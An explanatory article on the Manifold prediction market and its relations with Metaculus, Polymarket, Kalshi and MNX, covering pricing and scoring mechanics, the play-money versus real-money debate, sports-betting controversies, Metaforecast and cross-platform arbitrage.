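# Manifold and the other forecasting platforms: relations with Metaculus, Polymarket and the tools that connect them

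## How does Manifold differ from Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi?

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money on future events. Users trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so readers can treat the price as a probability. If a contract that pays 1 unit costs 0.55, traders are in effect putting the chance of the event at about 55%. Polymarket and Kalshi are also prediction markets, but they use real money. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these probabilities and scores each user once the answer is known.

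### The four organisations

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, and their company, Manifold Markets, Inc., still runs it. The site's currency is mana (M). Every new user gets M1,000 free and can buy more, but users cannot convert mana back into cash, according to Manifold's FAQ. For about six months from September 2024, the site also had a second currency, sweepcash, which winners could redeem for dollars under Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*. Any user may write a question, and the user who wrote it later decides the answer, using personal judgement if necessary. Moderators overturn the decision only in exceptional cases. Participants can win mana and some standing among other users.

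Metaculus is older than Manifold. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, and Greg Laughlin, an astronomer, started it with Max Wainwright in 2015. In September 2022, it announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose (Metaculus 2022). According to its general FAQ, anyone with an account may propose a question, but moderators select and edit the proposals, and only administrators may resolve the published questions. Forecasters compete for medals and, in tournaments, for modest cash prizes. The autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup offered a $5,000 pool, plus $2,500 if the community's combined forecast beats that of a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

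Polymarket is a private company that Shayne Coplan founded in New York in 2020. Its customers deposit cryptocurrency and can win real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, fined it $1.4 million in January 2022 for running an unregistered exchange, and Polymarket then shut out US customers until December 2025. Its staff write the questions. On the main international site, only approved proposers may propose an answer, and they post a bond with it. Anyone may dispute the answer, and if the dispute persists, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on it.

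Kalshi is a private company that Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara founded in 2018. It obtained a CFTC licence before it opened for trading in 2021. It writes its own contracts, files them with the regulator and settles them itself, using the sources named in each contract. Customers bet and win dollars.

The sites' sizes are hard to compare because they count different things. By July 2026, Metaculus had collected more than 4.03 million predictions on about 24,600 questions, about 11,900 of which had resolved. The real-money exchanges report trading volume. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, put Kalshi's at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including about $68 billion in parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. Polymarket's volume in July 2026 was about $12.9 billion. In one week of September, traders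 across the industry exchanged $19.46 billion, 80.5% of it on Kalshi, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

Most of this money has little to do with the politics and science questions that Manifold and Metaculus users care about. Sports made up over four fifths of Polymarket's July volume. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) counted $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections, less than a seventh of the volume in that one September week. Manifold has no comparable dollar figure because mana has no cash value. Its known grants, about $1.5 million from the FTX Future Fund and $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, give some idea of the difference in scale.

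### How each site arrives at a probability

On Manifold a trader usually deals with an automated market maker, a formula that always gives a price, so nobody has to wait for another person to take the other side. If other users have standing offers at a suitable price, the site fills those first. The simplest market-maker formula holds a pool of YES and NO shares and keeps the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares constant. Each YES share pays M1 if the event happens, and each NO share pays M1 if it does not. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by all the shares in the pool, so a market that opens with 100 of each starts at 100/200, or 50%.

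A trader now pays M10 for YES:

1. The M10 becomes 10 YES and 10 NO shares, since one of each is always worth exactly M1. Both lots go into the pool, which now holds 110 and 110.
2. The product has to return to 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 110 NO shares in the pool, that leaves room for 10,000/110, or about 90.9, YES shares.
3. The trader receives the surplus, about 19.1 YES shares, at an average price of roughly 52 hundredths of a mana each.
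4. The new price is 110/(110 + 90.9), or about 54.8%.

In a larger pool, with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same M10 would move the price only to about 50.5%.

Maniswap, Manifold's own formula, generalises this one. A user quotes it in the discussion below *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a post on the site. If *y* and *n* are the numbers of YES and NO shares, the market maker holds *y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) constant, and the probability is *pn*/(*pn* + (1−*p*)*y*). Setting *p* to 0.5 gives the simple version. Changing *p* lets a question open at a price other than 50% without leaving shares unused. Under the simple rule, a creator with M100 who wants to start at 33% can put in 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares, which leaves 50 NO shares out of the pool. With *p* at 0.33, all 200 shares go in. Manifold applies the general version only to yes/no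 questions. On multiple-choice questions it fixes *p* at 0.5, and in the post's worked example a user who adds M1,000 to such a market raises the value of the pool by only M377.

Metaculus combines the probabilities that forecasters state. Its published figure, the community prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*, so with five forecasts the newest counts about 3.4 times as much as the oldest. If five people forecast 40, 50, 55, 60 and 90%, the plain median is 55%, while the average is 59% because the 90 pulls it up. The weighted median is 60% if they forecast in that order and 50% if they forecast in the reverse order. Metaculus also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later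 ones.

Polymarket and Kalshi use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best bid for a YES contract is 54 cents and the cheapest offer is 56, the midpoint is usually read as a probability of 55%. This reading is less reliable when the gap is wide. A bid of 20 and an offer of 90 also have a midpoint of 55. Moallemi and Robinson (2024) point out in *pm-AMM* that automated market makers came out of research on prediction markets, yet most of the volume on crypto prediction markets goes through order books. They suggest that existing formulas for automated market makers suit these contracts badly, because how much a price moves depends on the current probability and the time left.

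A rich or confident person can therefore move a market much more than a median. A trader who spends M100 in the small pool above moves YES from 50% to 80%. On Metaculus, the person at 90% could go to 99% and the plain median would not change. If the person at 40% switched to 95%, the median would rise only to the next forecast up, 60%, and in a crowd of several hundred the shift would be hard to see.

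One trader's ability to move a market's price can be a strength or a weakness, depending on the trader. In October 2024 a French trader held about $30 million of bets on Donald Trump through four Polymarket accounts while Trump's price climbed to 60%, and some observers suspected that his buying explained the climb. Polymarket found no evidence of manipulation, and he won about $85 million. A market lets better-informed traders have more influence and rewards others for trading against someone who is merely stubborn, whereas a median gives the best-informed forecaster no more weight than anyone else.

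Because anyone can open a market on Manifold and decide how it resolves, the site also has a huge number of small and personal questions, such as whether a particular user will finish *War and Peace* this year. Metaculus treats resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, much like a legal contract, and it tries to approve only as many questions as its forecasters can attend to. Manifold therefore covers far more subjects, but many of its prices reflect only a handful of trades, and traders have to consider how the creator will resolve the question as well as whether the event will happen.

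### How to score a forecast

Most comparisons of these sites use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Calibration, by contrast, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives the example of a calibrated forecaster whose 70% predictions come true roughly 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not very useful. Somebody who says 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, but those forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and their Brier score is 0.25. If a forecaster says 80% on some questions and 20% on the rest, and the events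 happen at those rates, the forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.16.

Metaculus grades its users with a related measure, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is "proper", which means that people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who thinks an event is 80% likely. On the site's scale, a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. This person's expected score is 28 if they report 80%, 21 if they report 90%, and −34 if they report 99%.

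### What mana and Metaculus points reward

When no money is at stake, the scoring system has to motivate forecasters. In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether such a system should reward absolute accuracy (being close to the truth) or relative accuracy (being closer than other people). Nobody wants to reward absolute accuracy alone, he noted, since players could earn high scores by predicting that the sun will rise. Manifold, like real-money markets, rewards only relative accuracy, because a trader profits by being more accurate than whoever took the other side. Metaculus points, the site's main score at the time, rewarded both, so even the first person to forecast on a question could gain points.

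Metaculus's scoring could reward answering many questions over answering them well. On one question about a Russian invasion of Ukraine, a forecaster stood to gain 58 points if it happened and 32 if it did not. Alexander imagined Susan, who researches each question for an hour and is always right, and Randy, who enters a gut feeling every ten seconds. Randy answers 360 questions in the hour Susan spends on one. If a perfect answer earns about 200 points and a lazy one about 50, he earns about 90 times as many points as she does. Alexander conceded that the actual leaderboard contained many excellent forecasters, but he had never heard anyone mention their Metaculus score in conversation.

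In late 2023, Metaculus replaced points with a Baseline score for absolute accuracy and a Peer score for accuracy relative to other forecasters. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so Randy cannot farm them. He can probably still do well on the Baseline leaderboard, which adds up scores across questions, because a quick guess on an easy question usually scores better than a forecast of 50%. Tournament prizes now depend on the Peer score. Each person's share of the money is proportional to the square of their total, so someone with 200 points gets four times as much as someone with 100, and a negative total earns nothing.

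In theory, mana is a cleaner measure of skill, but it is imperfect because users can buy it and Manifold gives it out for daily betting streaks and for referring friends. Alexander thought ranking people by trading profit mostly solved the problem of purchased mana.

Alexander was more worried about mana being locked up in long-running markets. In early 2022, a Manifold market gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming president. A user who staked their whole starting allowance of M1,000 against him would have lowered the price only to 2%, and would have made M35 after two and a half years. Few people would bother, so the price stayed too high. Alexander argued that Metaculus would get this sort of question right because its forecasters don't have to lock up a stake.

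His proposed remedy was an interest-free loan of M10 for use in a single market. Manifold now lends against positions that users already hold. Every user can claim a daily interest-free loan worth 1–3% of the value of their positions, depending on their membership tier, up to 5% of their equity on any one market. These loans free up most of a user's mana if it is spread across many small long-term bets, but very little if it is in one big bet. Paying members can borrow more on demand, but the interest is 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, far more than the roughly 1% a year they could earn by betting against the wrestler.

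## How have Manifold and its rivals cooperated, competed and argued?

### Play money against real money

Manifold's founders defended play money from the start, although they also hoped to move beyond it. In the launch post of early 2022, Manifold Markets called it "just as fun and predictive". James Grugett, who signed the post, argued mainly that it was convenient, because newcomers could trade as soon as they signed in, whereas real-money sites required a credit card first. He expected accurate prices as long as some traders were playing to win. Traders who were right would have more mana for later bets and those who were wrong would have less, so influence would shift towards good forecasters, unlike in a Twitter poll.

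Manifold also chose play money "for regulatory reasons", as Grugett said in a June 2024 talk that the company put online. In the comments under the launch post, a team member had told a reader that a version with real money or cryptocurrency was "very high on our priorities". The founders seem to have thought play money was good enough to start with and much less likely to attract regulators' attention.

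Play money also made it easier to let anyone write a question and settle it. Grugett's example was "Will I enjoy moving to Miami". One reader said a creator could cheat by betting against a 90% favourite from a second account and then resolving the question the wrong way, but thought other users would notice and stay away. Another objected that nobody can check whether somebody enjoyed Miami. The Manifold team replied that such questions would attract little betting, so cheats would have little to gain.

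That reply is much weaker once people can win dollars. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of January 2026 that traders bet over $100 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and that the token holders who decide disputed answers switched sides several times before settling on no. Alexander had begged Polymarket's staff for new features and was told that they were too busy making the rules clearer.

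The case for real money is that people think harder when they can lose something. Front Office Sports' *Polymarket and Kalshi CEOs Say They're Changing the World* reports that Shayne Coplan of Polymarket went further, telling *60 Minutes* that prediction markets give more accurate information than polls and the mainstream media. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, answered in Asterisk (2026) that the big exchanges had not shown they were more accurate than earlier forecasting methods.

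Manifold's founders admitted another weakness of play money. In the summer of 2023, South Korean scientists claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Manifold's market on the claim went viral, and many people came from Twitter to bet on it. The claim did not hold up. The writer Erik Hoel criticised prediction markets over the episode, comparing it to the trading frenzies in GameStop shares and crypto.

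In his reply to Hoel, Austin Chen conceded that the price had been consistently too high. He wrote that "dumb money" from new visitors had outweighed "smart money" from experienced traders for a week or so. He had bet against the crowd and made the largest profit on the market, worth about $2,000. But he pointed out that real money had not prevented the same problem on PredictIt, an older US site, where Andrew Yang's very online supporters pushed up his price during the 2020 primaries.

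Chen also thought the LK-99 price was better than a headcount. Twice as many people had bet on YES as on NO, yet the price stayed well below 40%. At 40%, a YES share costs 40 and the matching NO share costs 60, so the NO side has staked one and a half times as much money in total, or about three times as much per trader. Chen considered the market's lasting value to be its record of who had been right.

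The PredictIt example shows that enthusiasts will make bad bets even with real money, but free mana probably makes the problem worse, because every newcomer has some to bet and can lose it without losing any money. Traders who lose mana have less influence afterward, but when a crowd arrives within days, many readers will see the price before its influence has shrunk.

### Donations, sweepcash and the return to play money

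Manifold first tried to give mana some value in May 2022, by letting users donate it to charity. The company said at the time that one of the most common criticisms of the site was "Why should I care about trading fake currency?" The idea came from donor lotteries, in which people gamble with money they have set aside for charity. For every M100 a user donated, the company sent $1 to a charity the user picked from a list of more than 30. This let users bet with something they cared about while the company stayed within financial regulations.

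A user of both Manifold and Metaculus complained in *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the donations might not be adding anything. The money came from grants by funders close to the effective altruism movement, and most of it went to charities the movement already supported. Another Manifold user strongly agreed, but expected the problem to disappear once winners could withdraw and donate dollars that other traders had paid in. The complaint is fair about how much good the scheme did, but it matters less for the incentive to bet well, since a trader who wants a particular charity to get the money has reason to bet carefully wherever the money came from.

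In spring 2024, Stephen Grugett gave users four reasons for Manifold's pivot in *Why pivot*, the first being that "Manifold isn't working as a business". He believed real money could save the company and bring prediction markets to far more people. However, cash prizes would mean that the company might have to pay out on mana, which it had been giving away generously. Manifold therefore raised the price of a $1 donation from M100 to M1,000. In *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Thunberg (2024) urged users to give before the change on 1 May, which would reduce the donation value of M50,000 from $500 to $50.

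Grugett denied that this was a devaluation, because users who had been saving mana for charity could still donate all of it at the old rate, even beyond the usual site-wide limit of $10,000 a month. Many users were unhappy about the short notice. One of the three co-founders wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was trying to talk the other two out of the new rate while explaining it to the public.

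The cash prizes relied on a gap in US gambling law, which Alexander explained in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024). Customers buy points that have no cash value and receive sweepstakes tokens as a bonus. They gamble with the tokens and exchange their winnings for money. For the scheme to count legally as a prize draw, the company must also give free tokens to people who ask by post. Chumba Casino, which uses the same model, gave away $5 for each handwritten postcard.

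Manifold kept its mana markets and added a second market in sweepcash to selected questions. Both appeared on the same page but traded separately, according to Manifold's help pages. Each unit of sweepcash was worth $1. The Wikipedia article *Manifold (prediction market)* adds that users paid a 5% fee to withdraw it and nothing to donate it. Users also had to prove their identity, and people outside the United States could not take part. Manifold had to tighten its rules for settling questions too, for example by banning creators from resolving them as "N/A". These changes gave up some of the free entry and easy question-writing that Manifold had used to argue for play money.

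Sweepcash lasted from September 2024 until 28 March 2025. In a letter to investors, Manifold blamed its end on changes in regulation and competition. The company said that the CFTC had prohibited markets on elections and sports until the autumn of 2024, and that sweepstakes were a legally tested way around the ban. Those restrictions ended under the Trump administration, and Kalshi and Polymarket could then offer such markets openly, without a workaround.

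Kalshi became the largest of the exchanges and Manifold went back to play money, which few people had expected. When the CFTC proposed a stricter ban in May 2024, Alexander wrote "RIP Kalshi" and thought the proposal would probably not affect Manifold's plans.

### MNX and what became of Manifold

Stephen Grugett returned to real-money markets with a separate company, MNX, which he and Ian Philips, also of Manifold, announced in February 2026. They presented it as an exchange for everything connected with AI, from the rental price of computer chips to the shares of the companies that make them. One contract pays according to the highest score any AI reaches by the end of the year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. In June, DigitalToday reported that MNX had raised $6.4 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Village Global.

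The exchange added futures on the value of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 13 October, according to BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026). The contracts expire at the end of 2027, and customers can take positions worth up to three times the money they put in. If a company is still private by then, MNX will settle its contracts using valuations from funding rounds or private share sales, and as a last resort it can set the price itself.

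Alexander asked Grugett why he was starting again when Manifold was "a great site". Grugett's answer was hedging, which means betting to reduce a risk one already has, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of March 2026. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had just made a similar argument. He argued that a market needs people willing to lose money on average and keep coming back. He thought that today's markets mostly rely on people with bad opinions, which tempts the platforms to seek out more of them. Hedgers would also accept an average loss, because they are buying insurance.

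His example was an investor in a biotech company whose shares will end up between $80 and $120 if the Purple Party wins the next election, and between $60 and $100 if the Yellow Party does. The investor bets $10 on Yellow at even odds. The investor loses $10 if Purple wins and gains $10 if Yellow wins, so the range is $70 to $110 either way. The election no longer affects the investor, who might be happy to pay a little for that.

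MNX competes with Polymarket only slightly. Both have taken bets on Anthropic's value, and MNX advertises prediction markets on which customers can bet with borrowed money. But according to Alexander's account of the plan, hedging is the last part of the business that could support another billion-dollar company, because Polymarket and Kalshi already serve gamblers well and Metaculus already gathers information well. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423* carried MNX's description of itself as "targeting sophisticated traders", and BigGo Finance compared it with the crypto exchanges OKX and Bitget. MNX had no US customers in October. In November, Manifold's users gave it a 20% chance of reaching $100 million in trading volume during 2026, an amount that is less than 1% of what Polymarket handled in July alone.

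Manifold still runs on mana, and it has become partly an advertisement for MNX. In November 2026, users could bet mana in Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* market on the price of MNX's Anthropic contract, which then implied a value of $1,739 billion. The page also had a link for trading the same contract with real money. The market had attracted 104 traders.

### Markets against scored forecasts

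The launch post also set Manifold apart from Metaculus. James Grugett complained that a small team of moderators chose the questions on existing sites. He thought their insistence on objective resolution criteria kept them to narrow subjects that were easy to judge. Manifold would let people ask what they wanted to know and trust the person asking to judge the answer.

Bloggers, users and former staff have carried on much of this argument since. Alexander disliked how Metaculus's old points rewarded quantity, but he admitted in *Play Money And Reputation Systems* that the system somehow worked and that he would think better of someone on the leaderboard. He wanted a ranking good enough for Wall Street firms to guarantee interviews to the people at the top, and he did not think the existing ones would stay reliable with that much at stake. A reader of Astral Codex Ten agreed that any system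 where everyone can gain points encourages spam, and noted that PredictIt worked fine even though its fees left traders worse off on average.

Manifold users could also become rich without forecasting well. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the site paid users for asking engaging questions, even if the questions weren't useful. The critic also objected to "whalebait", markets that users won by guessing how much the richest users would spend. A defender of the site agreed that both criticisms had been true in the past. But the defender said that since the 2024 pivot, creators had put up the mana for their own markets and earned only a small fee on the trades, so writing questions usually cost them mana.

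In his reply to Hoel, Chen argued that markets have an edge over polls because people can show how strongly they believe something by betting more. But he also conceded that traders can see the price, which encourages groupthink. Metaculus hides its early forecasts, but a market cannot easily do the same because people need to know the price before they trade.

By the time Chen left Manifold in April 2024, he had wider doubts. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, he wrote that yes/no markets give too little information to guide decisions, and that turning a real concern into a precise question is laborious and loses much of what was interesting about it. He also wrote that Manifold's own markets had not meaningfully guided the company's decisions. Two months later, however, James Grugett told an audience that the site's markets on the sweepstakes plan, including one on whether the CFTC would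 take legal action, were giving the company "very useful information".

Schwarz came to a similar conclusion about Metaculus, although he was not replying to Chen. He wrote in Asterisk that the platform had published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years "with minimal institutional impact". He did not think real money had solved the problem. Of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, he found 6,797 (about 3.5%) that might be useful to somebody making a decision. In 2021 Kalshi tried weekly questions on COVID cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended, but these attracted an average of only $8,000 each. Schwarz found no sign that hospitals or disease agencies had used them.

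Some of the most successful forecasters have been just as sceptical. Marcus Abramovich, then the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, had also made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. In a comment that Alexander quoted in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24*, Abramovich compared forecasting to the card game Magic: The Gathering, which is fun and has some relation to useful things but isn't really useful by itself.

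After the US government had in effect legalised prediction markets, Richard Hanania concluded in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* that they would not transform the search for knowledge unless somebody also found a way to make good forecasting prestigious. Enthusiasts had long believed that the law was the main obstacle. Mana and Metaculus scores are both meant to give good forecasters prestige, but so far they impress mainly people who already follow forecasting.

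### Manifest and the argument over sports betting

The rivals have also been on friendly terms. In 2025, Manifold's newsletter, *Above The Fold*, was recommending Polymarket's newsletter to its readers. They met mainly at Manifest, a forecasting conference that Manifold first held in Berkeley, California, in September 2023. The guests that year included the election forecaster Nate Silver, who later became an adviser to Polymarket, and the economist Robin Hanson. Coplan had founded Polymarket after reading Hanson's work, according to Truthdig's *What Are the Chances*.

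At the first Manifest, a *New York Times* reporter watched a man he was interviewing bet on his phone that the newspaper would write about Manifold that year. Many attendees would have approved. They argued that insiders have the best information and that their bets bring that information into the price. In January 2026, Alexander still held this view of insider trading on the real-money exchanges. He thought it was bad for the other traders but good for people who only want to know the odds.

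James Grugett told the audience at Manifest 2024 that the conference was twice the size of the first. Kalshi and Polymarket both sponsored Manifest in past years, and in 2025 Kalshi held a session there on the sports markets it had launched about six months earlier. Neither company sponsored the 2026 conference, and both declined to tell Brian Kahn why when he covered it for *Wired* in *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They're Not Happy About It* (2026).

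Kahn found that many people who had wanted legal prediction markets for years were worried by the ones they got. Schwarz told him that sports betting was "degenerate gambling" and that the apps were "straight-up predatory". David Bensoussan, who has made $1.6 million trading on prediction markets, could see why an official dealing with Iran or Israel might want a market price, but not what sports had to do with informing the public.

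The attendees also had practical worries. Researchers writing in *Science* that April had warned that the "gambling-like design" of prediction markets raised public health concerns, and several state-level lawsuits sought to ban them. If public opinion turned against sports betting, markets on political and scientific questions could disappear too. Bensoussan suggested that the companies lobby Democrats, as the crypto industry had. Schwarz wondered whether the best outcome might be a federal ban on sports gambling that left the other markets alone.

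Such a ban would hurt Kalshi much more than Polymarket. By Kahn's figures, sports had made up roughly 80% of Kalshi's trading volume since July 2024 and 39% of Polymarket's, although Polymarket's share was far higher in July 2026. Kalshi rejects the comparison with bookmakers. A spokesperson told Kahn that its customers trade with each other, as on a stock exchange, and that the company does not win when they lose. This is a real difference in how the business makes money, but it does little to answer Schwarz's complaint about addiction and apps that lead people to think they won't lose.

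Alexander, whose grant programme gave Manifold some of its first money, had already apologised in January for his part. "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad," he wrote in Astral Codex Ten. He explained that in 2021 it had not seemed plausible that a government would keep the normal restrictions on sports gambling but let prediction markets offer as much of it as they liked.

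## How do forecasts and traders move between platforms?

### Metaforecast

In early 2021, anyone who wanted to know what forecasters thought about a subject had to search a dozen sites. That March, Nuño Sempere and Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that built forecasting and estimation software, launched Metaforecast to gather forecasts in one place. In *Introducing Metaforecast*, they called forecasting a public good and said that having so many platforms made it far less useful. Platforms worded similar questions differently, and some gave odds while others gave probabilities or whole distributions.

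Metaforecast was a search engine for forecasts. Once a day, it collected the current forecasts from each platform, either through the platform's API or by reading its web pages. At launch it covered about 2,100 open questions from more than ten platforms, including about 1,200 from Metaculus. Later versions added charts of past forecasts and let other websites embed them.

Sempere and Gooen also rated each forecast from one to five stars to show readers how far to trust it. A Metaculus question with 2,000 predictions is more reliable than one with three, but it is harder to compare three predictions on Metaculus with £1,000 of bets on a British exchange. They based the stars on the platform, the number of forecasts and, for markets, the liquidity (roughly, how much money stands ready to trade). In Sempere's original rules, a Metaculus question got two stars if it had fewer than 100 forecasts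 and four if it had more than 300. A Polymarket question got three stars if it had more than $1,000 of liquidity and two otherwise. He later averaged in other forecasters' opinions, which mostly raised Polymarket's rating. The stars were still a matter of judgement, and Metaforecast's users were told so. Past accuracy would have been a better basis, but the platforms asked questions of different difficulty, so their scores weren't comparable.

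The same round of Astral Codex Ten grants gave Manifold $20,000 and Metaforecast $10,000 in December 2021, Sempere reported in his newsletter. He seems to have added Manifold to Metaforecast soon afterwards, since his first program for collecting its markets used a web address that still contained the company's original name, Mantic Markets. His later rule gave a Manifold market two stars if users had traded more than M100 in the past day, or more than M50 if the pool was larger than M500. Every other market got one star, so a market could lose a star after a day of little trading. Even the busiest Manifold market got no more stars than a Metaculus question with a few dozen forecasts.

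Metaforecast listed similar questions side by side but did not merge their forecasts into one probability. A reader who found 55% on one site and 60% on another had only the star ratings to help choose between them. Merging the forecasts would have required checking that the two questions were equivalent, which is often harder than it looks.

Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the Metaforecast site had not worked for some time and that QURI would formally wind it down. He was leaving to work at Google DeepMind, and QURI would have no full-time staff.

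### Arbitrage between real-money sites

Traders can also connect platforms when price differences let them profit. Suppose YES costs 55 cents on one real-money site and NO on the same question costs 40 cents on another. A trader who buys both pays 95 cents and receives a dollar however the question resolves, for a profit of 5 cents.

Those 5 cents can disappear quickly:

- **Fees.** If each site charges 1 cent, 3 cents are left.
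- **Waiting.** The trader has now tied up 97 cents. If the question takes six months to settle and a savings account pays 4% a year, the trader gives up about 1.9 cents of interest, which leaves about 1 cent.
- **Different settlements.** If there is a 5% chance that both contracts lose, the average payout is 95 cents instead of a dollar. This removes the whole original gain, even with no fees and no waiting.

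*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives a real example of the third problem, markets on the day's highest temperature in New York. Kalshi uses the reading from Central Park, and Polymarket uses the one from LaGuardia Airport. If both sites had a market on whether the temperature will pass 90°F, a trader could buy YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket. Both bets would lose if Central Park reached 89°F and LaGuardia reached 91°F, and both would win if the readings were reversed. The trade is therefore a gamble on the weather at two stations, not an arbitrage.

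Gebele and Matthes compared more than 100,000 events from ten platforms between 2018 and 2025. Only about 6% appeared on more than one platform at the same time. Prices for matching questions differed by 2–4% on average after trading costs, even in busy markets. They attribute these differences to the way the platforms are built rather than to disagreement about the events. A trader who holds YES on one exchange and NO on another cannot cancel the two positions, and has to leave money on both exchanges until the question settles.

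Traders probably could have made less profit than the gaps suggest. A 3% gain that takes a year to collect is worth less than the interest on a savings account. The calculation also assumes that one person may legally trade on both sites, but Polymarket barred US customers for almost four of the years in the study.

Arbitrage within one exchange avoids most of these problems. If three candidates are the only possible winners of an election and their YES contracts cost 45, 30 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and receive a dollar whoever wins. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) put the total profit from arbitrage inside Polymarket at about $39.6 million, which it describes as modest compared with arbitrage on crypto exchanges.

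### Why long shots stay too expensive

The cost of waiting for a payout also keeps the prices of unlikely events too high. If an event that cannot happen trades at 3 cents a year before the question settles, someone who buys NO for 97 cents will make 3 cents. That is a return of 3.1%, but a savings account at 4% pays more, so nobody has a reason to push the price below about 4 cents. Over ten years, the price of an impossible event could stay as high as 32 cents, because 68 cents in the savings account would also grow to a dollar.

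An exchange can remove most of this effect by paying interest on money in open bets. Kalshi has paid between 3.25% and 4.05% a year, and Polymarket has offered 4% on at least one long-running market. Traders still face the cost of trading, however. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found that on Polymarket the gap between the best bid and the best offer was much wider for unlikely outcomes. Metaforecast's users were warned that prediction markets rarely go above 95% or below 5%.

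Mana earns no interest in a bank, but traders who lock it up in a long-term market still can't use it for other bets, as the market on the wrestler's presidential chances showed. A trader gave another example in *Manifold Markets* (2024), a blog post comparing the site with other markets. Manifold's users gave a 7% chance that medicine would master head transplants within ten years. Betting against this meant putting down M93 to gain M7, a return that could be less than 1% a year. The trader expected to do much better on short-term questions.

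The same post attributed some of Manifold's high prices to a lack of attention. Markets opened at 50%, and somebody had to trade to move them. In one market, on whether a mining company's shares would reach $2 by the end of January, the trading days left had dropped from nine to two in a week. The trader thought the market's price should have fallen to about two ninths of its earlier level, but it had only roughly halved.

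### Copying prices into Manifold

Now suppose an event is at 55% on Manifold and 60% on Polymarket. YES costs 55 hundredths of a mana on Manifold, and NO costs 40 cents on Polymarket. The numbers again add up to 95, but one bet is in mana, so the trader can't lock in a dollar profit. The table shows what a trader would make on 100 contracts of each kind, before trading fees.

| Bets | Event happens | Event does not happen |
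|---|---|---|
| YES at 55 cents and NO at 40 cents on two dollar sites | +$5 | +$5 |
| YES at 55 on Manifold, in mana, and NO at 40 cents on Polymarket | +M45 and −$40 | −M55 and +$60 |
| YES at 55 in sweepcash, less the 5% withdrawal fee, and NO at 40 cents on a dollar site | $0 | +$5 |

In the second row, the trader has in effect bet $40 against the event. If the event happens, the M45 barely offsets the loss, because it would fund a charitable donation of only 4.5 cents at the rate Manifold set in 2024.

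Sweepcash made arbitrage possible for the six months it lasted, but only for people in the United States. Polymarket did not accept them at the time, so they had to make the other half of the trade on a site that did, such as Kalshi. The withdrawal fee could take the whole profit.

A Manifold trader can always copy Polymarket's prices. If a Polymarket price of 60% is right, 100 YES shares bought on Manifold for M55 will pay M60 on average, an expected gain of M5. The trader needs no opinion about the event but will still lose the M55 four times in ten, so copying is reliably profitable only over many bets, and only if Polymarket's prices are more accurate than Manifold's.

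The gain is also limited because each purchase raises the price. If a pool opened with 1,000 shares of each kind, under the simple formula, and now stands at 55%, a copier who buys until the price reaches 60% spends about M119 and gets about 207 shares, worth about M124 on average. Closing the entire gap therefore earns roughly M5. This is very little for a person's time, but it could be worthwhile for a program that watches hundreds of markets.

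In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets. In each market they placed a YES bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a NO bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but some of it remained after 60 days.

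Prices recovered more fully if another platform had the same question, which is consistent with traders checking Manifold's price against the other site's. It isn't proof, because Rasooly and Rozzi chose their bets at random but could not choose which questions had a duplicate elsewhere, and those questions may differ in other ways. Markets with more traders and more trading were also harder to shift. A second experiment with sweepcash gave broadly similar results, so random bets still affected prices when traders could win dollars.

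People copy forecasters as well as markets. A Manifold user called Jack wrote that he had moved one of the site's forecasts closer to that of FiveThirtyEight, a site known for its election models. One of Scott Alexander's readers thought such copying was a strength of markets, since a trader who is good at choosing whom to defer to will gain mana and influence.

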